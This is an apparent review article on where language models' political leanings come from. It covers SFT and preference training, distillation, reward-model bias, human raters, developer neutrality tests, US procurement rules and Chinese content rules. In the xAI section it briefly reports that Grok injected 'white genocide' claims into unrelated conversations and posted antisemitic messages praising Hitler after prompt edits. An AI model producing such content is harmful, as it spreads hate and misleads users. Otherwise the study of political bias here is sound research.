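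When Liu and colleagues listed the same options in reverse order, the trend mostly reversed, so that models trained on more Democratic answers looked more Republican. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, which option number to choose rather than which view to hold. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, much more for the training paths with DPO or GRPO than for SFT alone. The experiment is good evidence that training exaggerates a majority pattern in its data, but weaker evidence that the pattern was a set of values.

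### Removing a preference

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training can undo a political lean. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to make eleven versions of each model, with data mixtures ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. For Llama, agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then trained each version further.

A second round of SFT removed every preference, and the mixture it needed always had between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. With DPO, however, an even mixture left the models near where they had started, and a strongly Republican model needed a clear majority of Democratic answers to reach the middle. When both DPO and GRPO followed SFT, some models did not reach the middle with any mixture.

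The training path that amplified a lean least was therefore also the worst at removing one, which makes sense if its last stage changes the model little in either direction. SFT may overwrite a lean more strongly partly because its learning rate was forty times that of the other methods. Still, a developer can't assume that politically balanced preference data will remove a lean from an earlier stage.

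### Transfer through unrelated answers

Developers often use distillation, which trains a student model on answers written by a teacher model. Olmo 3, Alpaca and WildChat all rely on model-written answers. Liu and colleagues tested whether a political lean can pass from teacher to student when none of the answers concern politics.

Liu and colleagues chose pairs of trained Llama models that leaned towards opposite groups to serve as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from a common-sense test, 5,000 exam questions from MMLU and 5,000 school mathematics problems. Three smaller models then learned from these answers, and the researchers measured how much the two teachers' students differed in their agreement with the first group.

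| Model | Gap on questions the teachers trained on | Gap on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Student, OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Student, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Student, Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The gaps are in the expected direction for all three students, and also when Liu and colleagues group the results by question source or by the teacher's training path. But the gaps are small. On the questions the teachers had trained on, the students picked up 2% to 9% of the difference between their teachers.

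Some of the transfer may again involve option numbers. On the common-sense test, which has two numbered options, one teacher chose "1" up to 65 percentage points more often than the opposite teacher, and a student could copy that habit without learning any opinion. Option numbers can't explain all of the transfer, because the gap also appeared after training on MMLU, which uses letters, and on mathematics, where the teachers wrote out their solutions. A developer who filters political content out of another model's answers will probably remove most but perhaps not all of the risk of inheriting its lean.

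### Two encyclopedias

In all of these experiments, the models learned from questions and replies. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained models on encyclopedia articles instead. They found 52,304 political topics with an article in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. They trained one copy of Qwen3 8B and one of Qwen3 32B on each encyclopedia's articles about these topics. Earlier research they cite found that Grokipedia's political content and sources were further right than Wikipedia's.

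The researchers afterwards measured how open each model was to other people's arguments, rather than the model's own opinions. A simulated user argued for or against a proposition from the Political Compass Test over five turns, and the researchers recorded whether the model accepted the user's argument by the end. Users with different politics defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching. The table shows how much more often the models accepted the left-wing user's argument, adjusted for the position defended and other features of the conversation.

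| Model | Before this training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +16.2 points | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed the advantage of left-wing users. Elbouanani and colleagues write that it reversed the order for the smaller model, and the unadjusted rates did shift towards right-wing users. But neither adjusted gap after Grokipedia training differs reliably from zero, so the results don't establish a reversal.

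Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, by 3 to 6 points, which suggests that further training on any encyclopedia has some effect. Comparing the two sources accounts for this effect and leaves a difference of 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger one. This difference may not be purely political, because the two sources' articles also differ in style and in the facts they include.

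Elbouanani and colleagues call the versions they had not trained further "base" models, but the Qwen3 8B they used had already been through post-training. Their result therefore shows that a post-trained assistant can lose a political asymmetry through next-token training on articles, without examples of how to answer political questions. It doesn't show where the asymmetry came from. They also warn that the experiment doesn't reproduce Grok.

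### From small models to commercial systems

The models in these experiments have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most went through one or two short rounds of training. Commercial developers train much larger models in many more stages, on data they rarely publish. The experiments show that example replies, preference pairs and encyclopedia articles can each change a model's political behaviour, but they can't show which of these changed the behaviour of GPT, Claude or Gemini, or how much human raters' opinions contributed.

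The size of the effects is especially hard to generalize to real training. Liu and colleagues found that amplification persisted when they added five exam questions for every opinion question. But only about one document in 38 in Olmo 3's SFT data has a political lean, so real training dilutes political content far more than their test did. On the other hand, they trained most of their models with LoRA, and amplification was stronger on average when they instead adjusted all the weights of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, as many developers do. Grokipedia had a smaller effect on the larger Qwen than on the smaller one, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

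A 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, offers some evidence from a commercial model that SFT is important. Bhatia and colleagues cite it as a sign that their own finding extends beyond political values. However, the post concerns safety behaviour, and a model could learn its political lean at a different training stage from its refusals.

A model can pick up a political lean from data that nobody regards as political, and a later stage of training on balanced data may not remove it. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they could ask the copy from each stage the same political questions and see where the answers change. They could then retrain from that point without the suspected examples. Outside researchers can do this only for open models such as Olmo 3, because it requires access to the training data.

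## Human raters and reward models

A common explanation for the political shift is that human raters prefer left-leaning replies, and preference optimization trains the model to produce them. A 2023 survey study by Santurkar and colleagues made this plausible. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), the study found that base models answered like people with low incomes and moderate views, while post-trained models answered like liberal, well-paid and well-educated Americans. OpenAI's raters were also mostly graduates.

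If the explanation is right, raters' political views should differ from the public's. Reward models, which learn from the ratings, should score one side's statements higher than the other's. Language models trained on ratings from people with different politics should also differ in their political leanings.

### Who the raters were

Chalkidis searched the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Only a few early projects had disclosed much about their raters.

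| | OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic, early assistant (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% US | All in the US |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 90% with a degree | Over 70% with a degree |
| Selection | Partly by agreement with the researchers | The most prolific workers, with no test of agreement |
| Instructions | Detailed guidelines, with helpfulness first | Interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit |

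These raters were younger and better educated than the general public, but none of the figures covers their political views. Young American graduates lean Democratic on average, but little can be inferred from that about a contractor in Southeast Asia. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without disclosing how many people made them or who they were. Since 2023, developers have published almost nothing about their raters, so the first prediction remains untested for newer models.

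Even when raters are known to lean one way, the lean might not be their own. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and hired contractors who tended to agree with them. The ratings therefore mix the contractors' opinions with the company's. They also depend on who rated each comparison, because raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time and OpenAI usually assigned just one contractor to each comparison to save money.

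Raters' politics affect some judgements more than others. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Party significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, but not whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted being vaccinated. Even when classifying the subject, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other as much as the raters did overall (κ = 0.51 for both).

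In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the replies as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did. Politics had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Developers mostly ask raters which reply is more helpful, so much of a typical preference dataset may reflect little of the raters' politics.

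### Left and right statements compared

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of the second prediction in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement called for police reform and the right-leaning one called for giving the police more support and power. Two of the researchers read random samples, and two language models checked that the statements had the intended leanings.

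Fulay and colleagues then scored every statement with three open reward models, from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects. They measured the lean as

(average score of left statements − average score of right statements) / pooled standard deviation.

All three reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap grew with model size. The models also differ in training data and methods, so size may not explain this trend. UltraRM, the largest, learned partly from comparisons that GPT-4 had rated, so its lean is a poor measure of human raters' preferences.

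The result fits the rater explanation, but the test leaves out balanced summaries, which post-trained models often give in reply to political questions. A reward model could score the left statement above the right one and a balanced summary above both, so training on its scores could make a model's free-text answers more neutral.

### The same lean from factual data

Fulay at first suspected the human labels, according to *Identifying Political Bias in AI* in Communications of the ACM. To test this, the team trained new reward models without human preferences, teaching base Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to score true statements above false ones.

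One study trained reward models on four datasets: TruthfulQA on misconceptions, FEVER on facts from Wikipedia, SciQ on school science, and about 4,000 simple statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. It trained each model on each dataset five times, using a different split of the data each time. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones.

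The lean usually grew with model size here too. This is better evidence than the comparison of the three public reward models, because the Pythia models share a pretraining corpus and each dataset stayed the same across sizes. But Fulay and colleagues adjusted all the weights of the smallest model and only a small set of added weights in the larger two, so the training method differed as well as the size. The 12 combinations also aren't independent, since they all started from the same model family.

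Political content in the factual data is unlikely to explain the models' political tilt. The researchers searched for it with a list of keywords, read the matches, and removed what they found before training. It made up about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset. They also checked 1,000 examples per dataset with GPT-3.5 and found very little. A keyword search can miss politically charged facts that contain no political words, but school science questions are unlikely to contain enough of these to tilt nearly every model.

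Writing style could also explain the link between truth and a left-wing lean. If false statements and right-wing statements both use words like "not" more often, a reward model trained to favour true statements could learn to penalise those words and so score right-wing statements lower. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. Its lean was similar to the reward models' on the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the result for that dataset. On the other three datasets, the two leans had no clear relation. The classifier can't detect subtler differences in style, so those could still affect the results.

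The facts may favour the left on some issues, such as climate change. The researchers' regression by topic allows a rough check of this. Each number in the table is the overall effect of a statement's political side plus the extra effect for that topic. Negative numbers mean higher scores for left-leaning statements. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can only be compared within a column.

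| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

In the right-hand column, the lean on climate change is close to the overall effect of −0.05, but it should be unusually large if factual knowledge caused the lean. The largest lean is on labour unions, where the two sides disagree mostly about values and economic interests. The reward models trained on facts also favour the right on the death penalty. Learning to give true statements high scores doesn't obviously explain these results.

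### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Developers build a reward model from a language model that has already been through pretraining, and often post-training, so it doesn't learn only from ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much the original model's values carry over to the reward model.

Researchers had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data, but the top answers were still variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.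 The word probabilities of the pretrained models showed the same contrast before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and data. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. It remained large with 13,000 comparisons and became small only with about 100,000. A similar number did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and the others. A clear gap also remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in another team's reward models, which were trained with a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

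By comparison, Ouyang and colleagues used contractors' rankings of replies to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields several comparisons, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a preference dataset of ordinary size can leave some of the original model's values in place.

The models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts could plausibly have inherited their left lean from pretraining data. They were Pythia models, which learned from The Pile, where the audit of training data counted about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A model might learn from such data to associate left-leaning positions with reliable-sounding text, and training it to reward truth would then bring out that association.

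Nobody has shown this directly. Christian and colleagues didn't measure left–right lean, and the values they did measure don't correspond closely to it. For example, Llama's reward models favoured words about fairness, which liberals tend to stress, and words about authority, which conservatives tend to stress. Training the Pythia reward models to prefer false statements would be a simple control. If they then favoured the right, the model must associate truth with the left. If they still favoured the left, the lean must come from something other than a preference for truth.

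### Whose survey answers reward models match

Raters who pass on their opinions should produce reward models that agree most with people like themselves. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the answers of many demographic groups, using US opinion surveys and PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with chatbots. For a question q, each answer option c gets a reward r(q, c), and

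P(c) = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, c′))

turns the rewards for all the options into percentages. Agreement with a group is 1 minus the distance between these percentages and the group's answers, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

Agreement depended more on the reward model than on the group. For all PRISM participants together, it ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. Some of this range may reflect only the scale of the rewards. If two options get rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives 73% and 27%. Doubling both rewards gives 88% and 12%, which changes agreement with every group even though the model still prefers the same option.

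The order of the groups was more stable across the seven reward models. On the US surveys, their rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.67 overall and 0.83 for political parties. The groups they matched best included Southerners, people with little formal education and people earning less than $30,000. They matched people with more extreme political views, on either side, relatively badly.

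This is nearly the opposite of what the rater explanation predicts, because the known raters were mostly graduates. It looks more like the profile Santurkar and colleagues found for base models. It may also be partly a statistical effect. A reward model with weak preferences spreads its percentages evenly, so it will look most like a group whose members disagree and least like one with firm, shared views.

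Elle's result makes it harder to argue that reward models are copies of their raters. It is compatible with the left lean found by Fulay and colleagues, even though both studies tested UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, because a reward model can prefer the left-leaning statement in most pairs without reproducing how liberals answer a whole survey.

### Changing the raters

The strongest test of the explanation is to change only the raters. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated raters in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two copies of a model with DPO on 500 opinion questions. The raters were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans for one copy, and the reverse for the other. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

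| Model | New questions answered differently by the two copies |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% |

In all five runs for each model, the differences were, on average, in the expected political direction. For Qwen, most of this difference remained on policy areas left out of the training. Feedback can therefore teach a model a political tendency that extends beyond the questions raters saw.

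These simulated raters agreed with others in their party far more than real raters do. Each one preferred whichever available answer was most popular with their party in the survey. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans prefer one of two answers, a real panel of nine Democrats and one Republican would prefer it about 58% of the time, and a panel of nine Republicans and one Democrat about 42%. In the simulation, the figures would be 90% and 10%.

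The effect also depends heavily on how the copies are trained. With gentler training, the two copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. In a separate test on an even smaller Qwen model, giving both copies feedback from the general population cut the difference from 31.9% to 3.8%. A company whose raters or users lean one way could thus reduce their influence by balancing the feedback before training.

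A change in a model's political answers doesn't by itself show that raters' politics caused it. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Both copies' political answers changed substantially, but the two usually answered similarly, and the changes had no clear liberal or conservative direction. The consistent direction of the changes in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues is therefore better evidence of raters' political influence than the number of answers that changed.

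Experiments with real raters have found smaller effects or measured something else. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), people from different political parties labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news, and models trained on each party's labels reflected some of that party's views. But the models agreed with one another more than the raters did. The models were also trained to classify comments rather than answer questions.

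Ali and colleagues came closer to normal post-training. They used DPO to train seven models on ratings from liberals and, separately, from conservatives. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but did not differ significantly in toxicity. The researchers didn't measure the models' political positions. Raters with the same politics often disagreed. On toxicity, agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because of this disagreement within each group, replacing one group with the other changes the ratings less than the simulation assumes.

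### When models do the rating

Many developers now use language models to rate replies, as in the Olmo 3 recipe. Chalkidis suggests this is one reason these developers' documents contain so little about human raters.

Models used as judges can have different priorities from human raters. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined how people and models choose between replies when principles such as honesty and harm avoidance conflict. Reward models trained on human ratings could match people's priorities closely, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as judges without such training, had noticeably different priorities.

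Telling the judge whose views to represent doesn't reliably help. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), models rated texts as if they were members of a demographic group. For offensiveness, this tended to lower base models' ratings, bringing them closer to people's, and to raise post-trained models' ratings, moving them further away. For politeness, the instruction shifted ratings in the direction the group actually differs from other people for only 5 of 11 groups. Elle likewise found that describing a group in the prompt barely improved a reward model's agreement with that group.

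Developers can also use a judge model to correct for political slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a model to place each reply on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing example, with 3 as balanced. A separate helpfulness score penalises replies that avoid the question. What the training rewards as balanced therefore depends on the judge model and the examples it is given.

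AI ratings make it hard to test whether a model's political lean comes from human raters. If an AI judge prefers left-leaning replies, it may have learned this from human raters years earlier, from its pretraining text, from another model's replies or from its developer's instructions. The model it trains may later become a judge itself, so human raters' opinions can pass from model to model. A survey of a company's current raters would not detect this influence.

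### How much raters can explain

A model's political stances can shift without human ratings. Bhatia and colleagues changed base models' stances by training them on example replies alone, before any preference optimization. Olmo 3's stances became stronger during post-training, although models and programs supply nearly all the replies and scores in its published recipe. People may have influenced the models that wrote the replies in both cases, but nobody rated the answers of the models being trained.

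A left-leaning reward model doesn't show that its raters leaned left, since Fulay and colleagues produced the same lean without preference ratings. Raters' preferences could still add to a lean that a reward model already has, and even a modest majority preference among raters can become much stronger in the trained model.

Falcon, Llama and Qwen have similar survey scores after post-training. Their developers may have hired people with similar opinions, or trained on similar replies from other models. Outsiders can't tell, because the companies haven't published enough about either.

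Raters' politics may therefore contribute to models' political answers, but the evidence does not establish how large the effect is or that it is the main cause. Measuring it directly would require two panels of real people with different politics to rate the same everyday replies. Researchers would train a copy of one model on each panel's ratings and a third copy on ratings from a representative sample, then compare the political answers of all three. Ali and colleagues already have ratings from liberals and conservatives, so a first step that would take little extra work is to give their trained models a political questionnaire.

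## What developers and governments ask for

Developers also change models' political answers on purpose, and governments have begun to tell them how. Evidence that a shift was deliberate is strongest when the developer has published a rule calling for it, described training that rewards it, and measured a change afterwards. A rule by itself shows only what the developer wanted, and a measured change could have come from new example replies or a different base model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have each published part of this evidence, but none of their tests compares a post-trained model with its base model.

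### OpenAI's rule and test

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI asks the models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to be objective by default. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override this default. A user who asks for a one-sided essay can get one, but the model shouldn't drift to one side because of the tone of the conversation. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

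OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) turns the rule into a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of fault:

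- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political stance in the question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one
- declining to discuss politics without a valid reason

This definition of bias concerns how a model conducts a conversation. A model that volunteers left-wing opinions scores as badly as one that volunteers right-wing opinions, so the score can't be converted into a left or right lean like those reported in the questionnaire studies.

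GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, so a 30% reduction from those is only three or four hundredths of a point. That may still be a real improvement, because the scale is strict. Even the replies that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

In every model family tested, charged liberal questions made replies less objective than charged conservative ones did. The models may go along with liberal users more readily, or OpenAI's liberal questions may have been more provocative.

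OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

The test has other limits. The grader is one of the models being graded, the detailed results cover American English only, and OpenAI left out answers that rely on web search. The company wrote that it built the evaluation to "test and train" its models but didn't describe the training. GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 may also differ in their base models, so the 30% can't be attributed to post-training.

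OpenAI has released newer models since then. In March 2026 it published a broader set of tests covering the whole Model Spec and reported that compliance had improved over time. It noted that a small part of that improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

### Anthropic's training for even-handedness

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes "character training", which rewards the model for replies that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. One of these is to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". On Claude.ai, a system prompt also adds explicit instructions on political neutrality to every conversation.

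Anthropic tests the result with paired prompts, one written from the left and the other from the right. A model scores poorly if it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for its opposite. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%. Anthropic still tests for political bias before releasing a model, and the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a section on it.

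When Anthropic introduced the test in November 2025, the company also ran it on competitors' models. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that GPT-5 was its least biased model. Both results can be correct, since OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own earlier models and looked for different faults.

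Neither set of scores measures how much character training contributed. To measure that, Anthropic would have to test the same model with and without it. The company has published its prompts and method, so outside researchers could at least run the test on matched pairs of open-weight models, one with character training and one without.

Paired prompts also miss bias that appears only when a model answers neutral questions. A model that writes equally good essays for and against government-run health insurance would get full marks, even if it recommended such insurance whenever someone asked a neutral question about healthcare. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic concedes there is no agreement on what counts as political bias or how to test for it.

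### Meta and xAI

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. It said it wanted a model that could understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Meta reported that Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and gave strongly slanted answers half as often as Llama 3.3 did.

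Meta didn't explain how it achieved this. Llama 4 also has a new base model, so the comparison with Llama 3.3 reflects changes in both pretraining and post-training. Meta's diagnosis is also incomplete. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B and found that the base model already leaned left, but Meta's own post-training moved it further left.

Llama 4's score of 66% on Anthropic's test suggests that Meta was still some way from meeting its aim. The score is consistent with Meta's claim of progress, because Llama 4 could be more balanced than its predecessor and still trail its competitors.

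xAI, the developer of Grok and now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has made its most visible changes through system prompts. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt and started to publish its prompts. That July, it added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI deleted the line. The company attributed the episode to instructions that a code update had introduced, and said the underlying language model wasn't the cause.

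Here the rule was public and Grok's behaviour changed almost immediately afterwards, which is better evidence of cause than most developers provide. But the rule was in a prompt, so this evidence shows very little about what xAI's training did to Grok's weights. The company presumably didn't intend the antisemitic posts.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots. The chatbots had generally changed little as politics in Washington shifted, and Grok was the one noticeable exception.

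### What the US government requires of its suppliers

The main American rule is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, though a company that sells to them may not want to maintain a separate model for everyone else. Agencies may buy only models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

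The order lets vendors comply with part of the second principle by disclosing a judgment instead of removing it, for example by sharing the system prompt or test results. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma but contains no test for neutrality. In October 2025 it still wasn't clear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

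The details came that December from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend money. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for more:

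- training steps that affect factual accuracy
- system prompts, especially on how the model should respond when information is contradictory
- results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- changes made to comply with another government's regulations

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The guidance sets no pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

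Agencies have turned the principles into quite different obligations. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a contract clause that says a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. Contractors must test for this, with paired prompts where feasible, and correct any material bias at their own expense.

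The order's ban on encoding judgments applies to what a developer does intentionally, while the Energy Department's clause applies to what the model does. If a company trained a model on ordinary example replies and it came out leaning left, as happened in several of the matched pairs, the company could truthfully deny encoding a partisan judgment and still breach the clause.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has instead softened its proposed requirements after objections from industry. In March 2026 it proposed that the government could end a contract if a supplier failed to meet the "Unbiased AI Principles", and could test models without disclosing how, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition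 policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "Unbiased AI Principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments have mostly disappeared from the final clause. Suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually.

The clause still lets the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

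One day later, the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo that still uses the original terms. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and provides template contract language that each part of the department may adapt. So a company that sells the same model to the Pentagon, the Energy Department and a GSA customer may face three different standards of neutrality.

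The order can't explain every policy described above, because Meta announced its aims for Llama 4 more than three months before Trump signed the order. OpenAI published its test afterwards but described the work as a "months-long effort", so the dates don't show whether the order influenced the test.

### China's content rules

China regulates what chatbots may tell the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023, require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

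A technical standard published in 2024 turned these duties into measurable targets. Developers keep one set of test questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. To meet both targets, a developer has to teach the model which political questions to answer, because a model that avoided politics altogether would refuse too much of the second set.

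These rules give Chinese developers a reason to change political answers during post-training, and they may have caused the shift towards China that Bladon and Bent measured in Qwen. The evidence for this is only circumstantial. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to research or models used only abroad, and Alibaba's compliance work may not explain how the downloadable Qwen answers in English. The other Chinese models in that study didn't clearly favour China, although their developers work under the same law.

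### Stated aims and outside tests

The best-known recent check on the companies' promises is a Washington Post audit from June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Schaul asked the models more than two dozen political questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written for an earlier study. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. Schaul recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

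OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed single-payer healthcare, higher taxes on the wealthy and abolishing the electoral college. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left-leaning side in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

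Companies that wanted a conservative model didn't reliably get one. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-only answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab describes as built on "conservative principles", gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output.

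OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. The test conditions may explain the difference. Schaul reached the models through the programming interface with his own system prompt, so Claude didn't have the neutrality instructions it receives on Claude.ai. Random variation between answers is an unlikely explanation, because he asked each question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable.

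The main objection is to the 30-word limit. Few people ask for such short answers, and 30 words may be too few to state a position, give a reason and mention the opposing view. Anthropic's spokesperson made this point, adding that Claude normally has more space for context. The earlier Dartmouth and Stanford study used the same instructions but allowed longer replies.

A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and found that the word limit had a large effect. With Schaul's instructions, the results were similar to his. The share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any system prompt. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same changes lowered the share from 38% to 17% and then to 9%.

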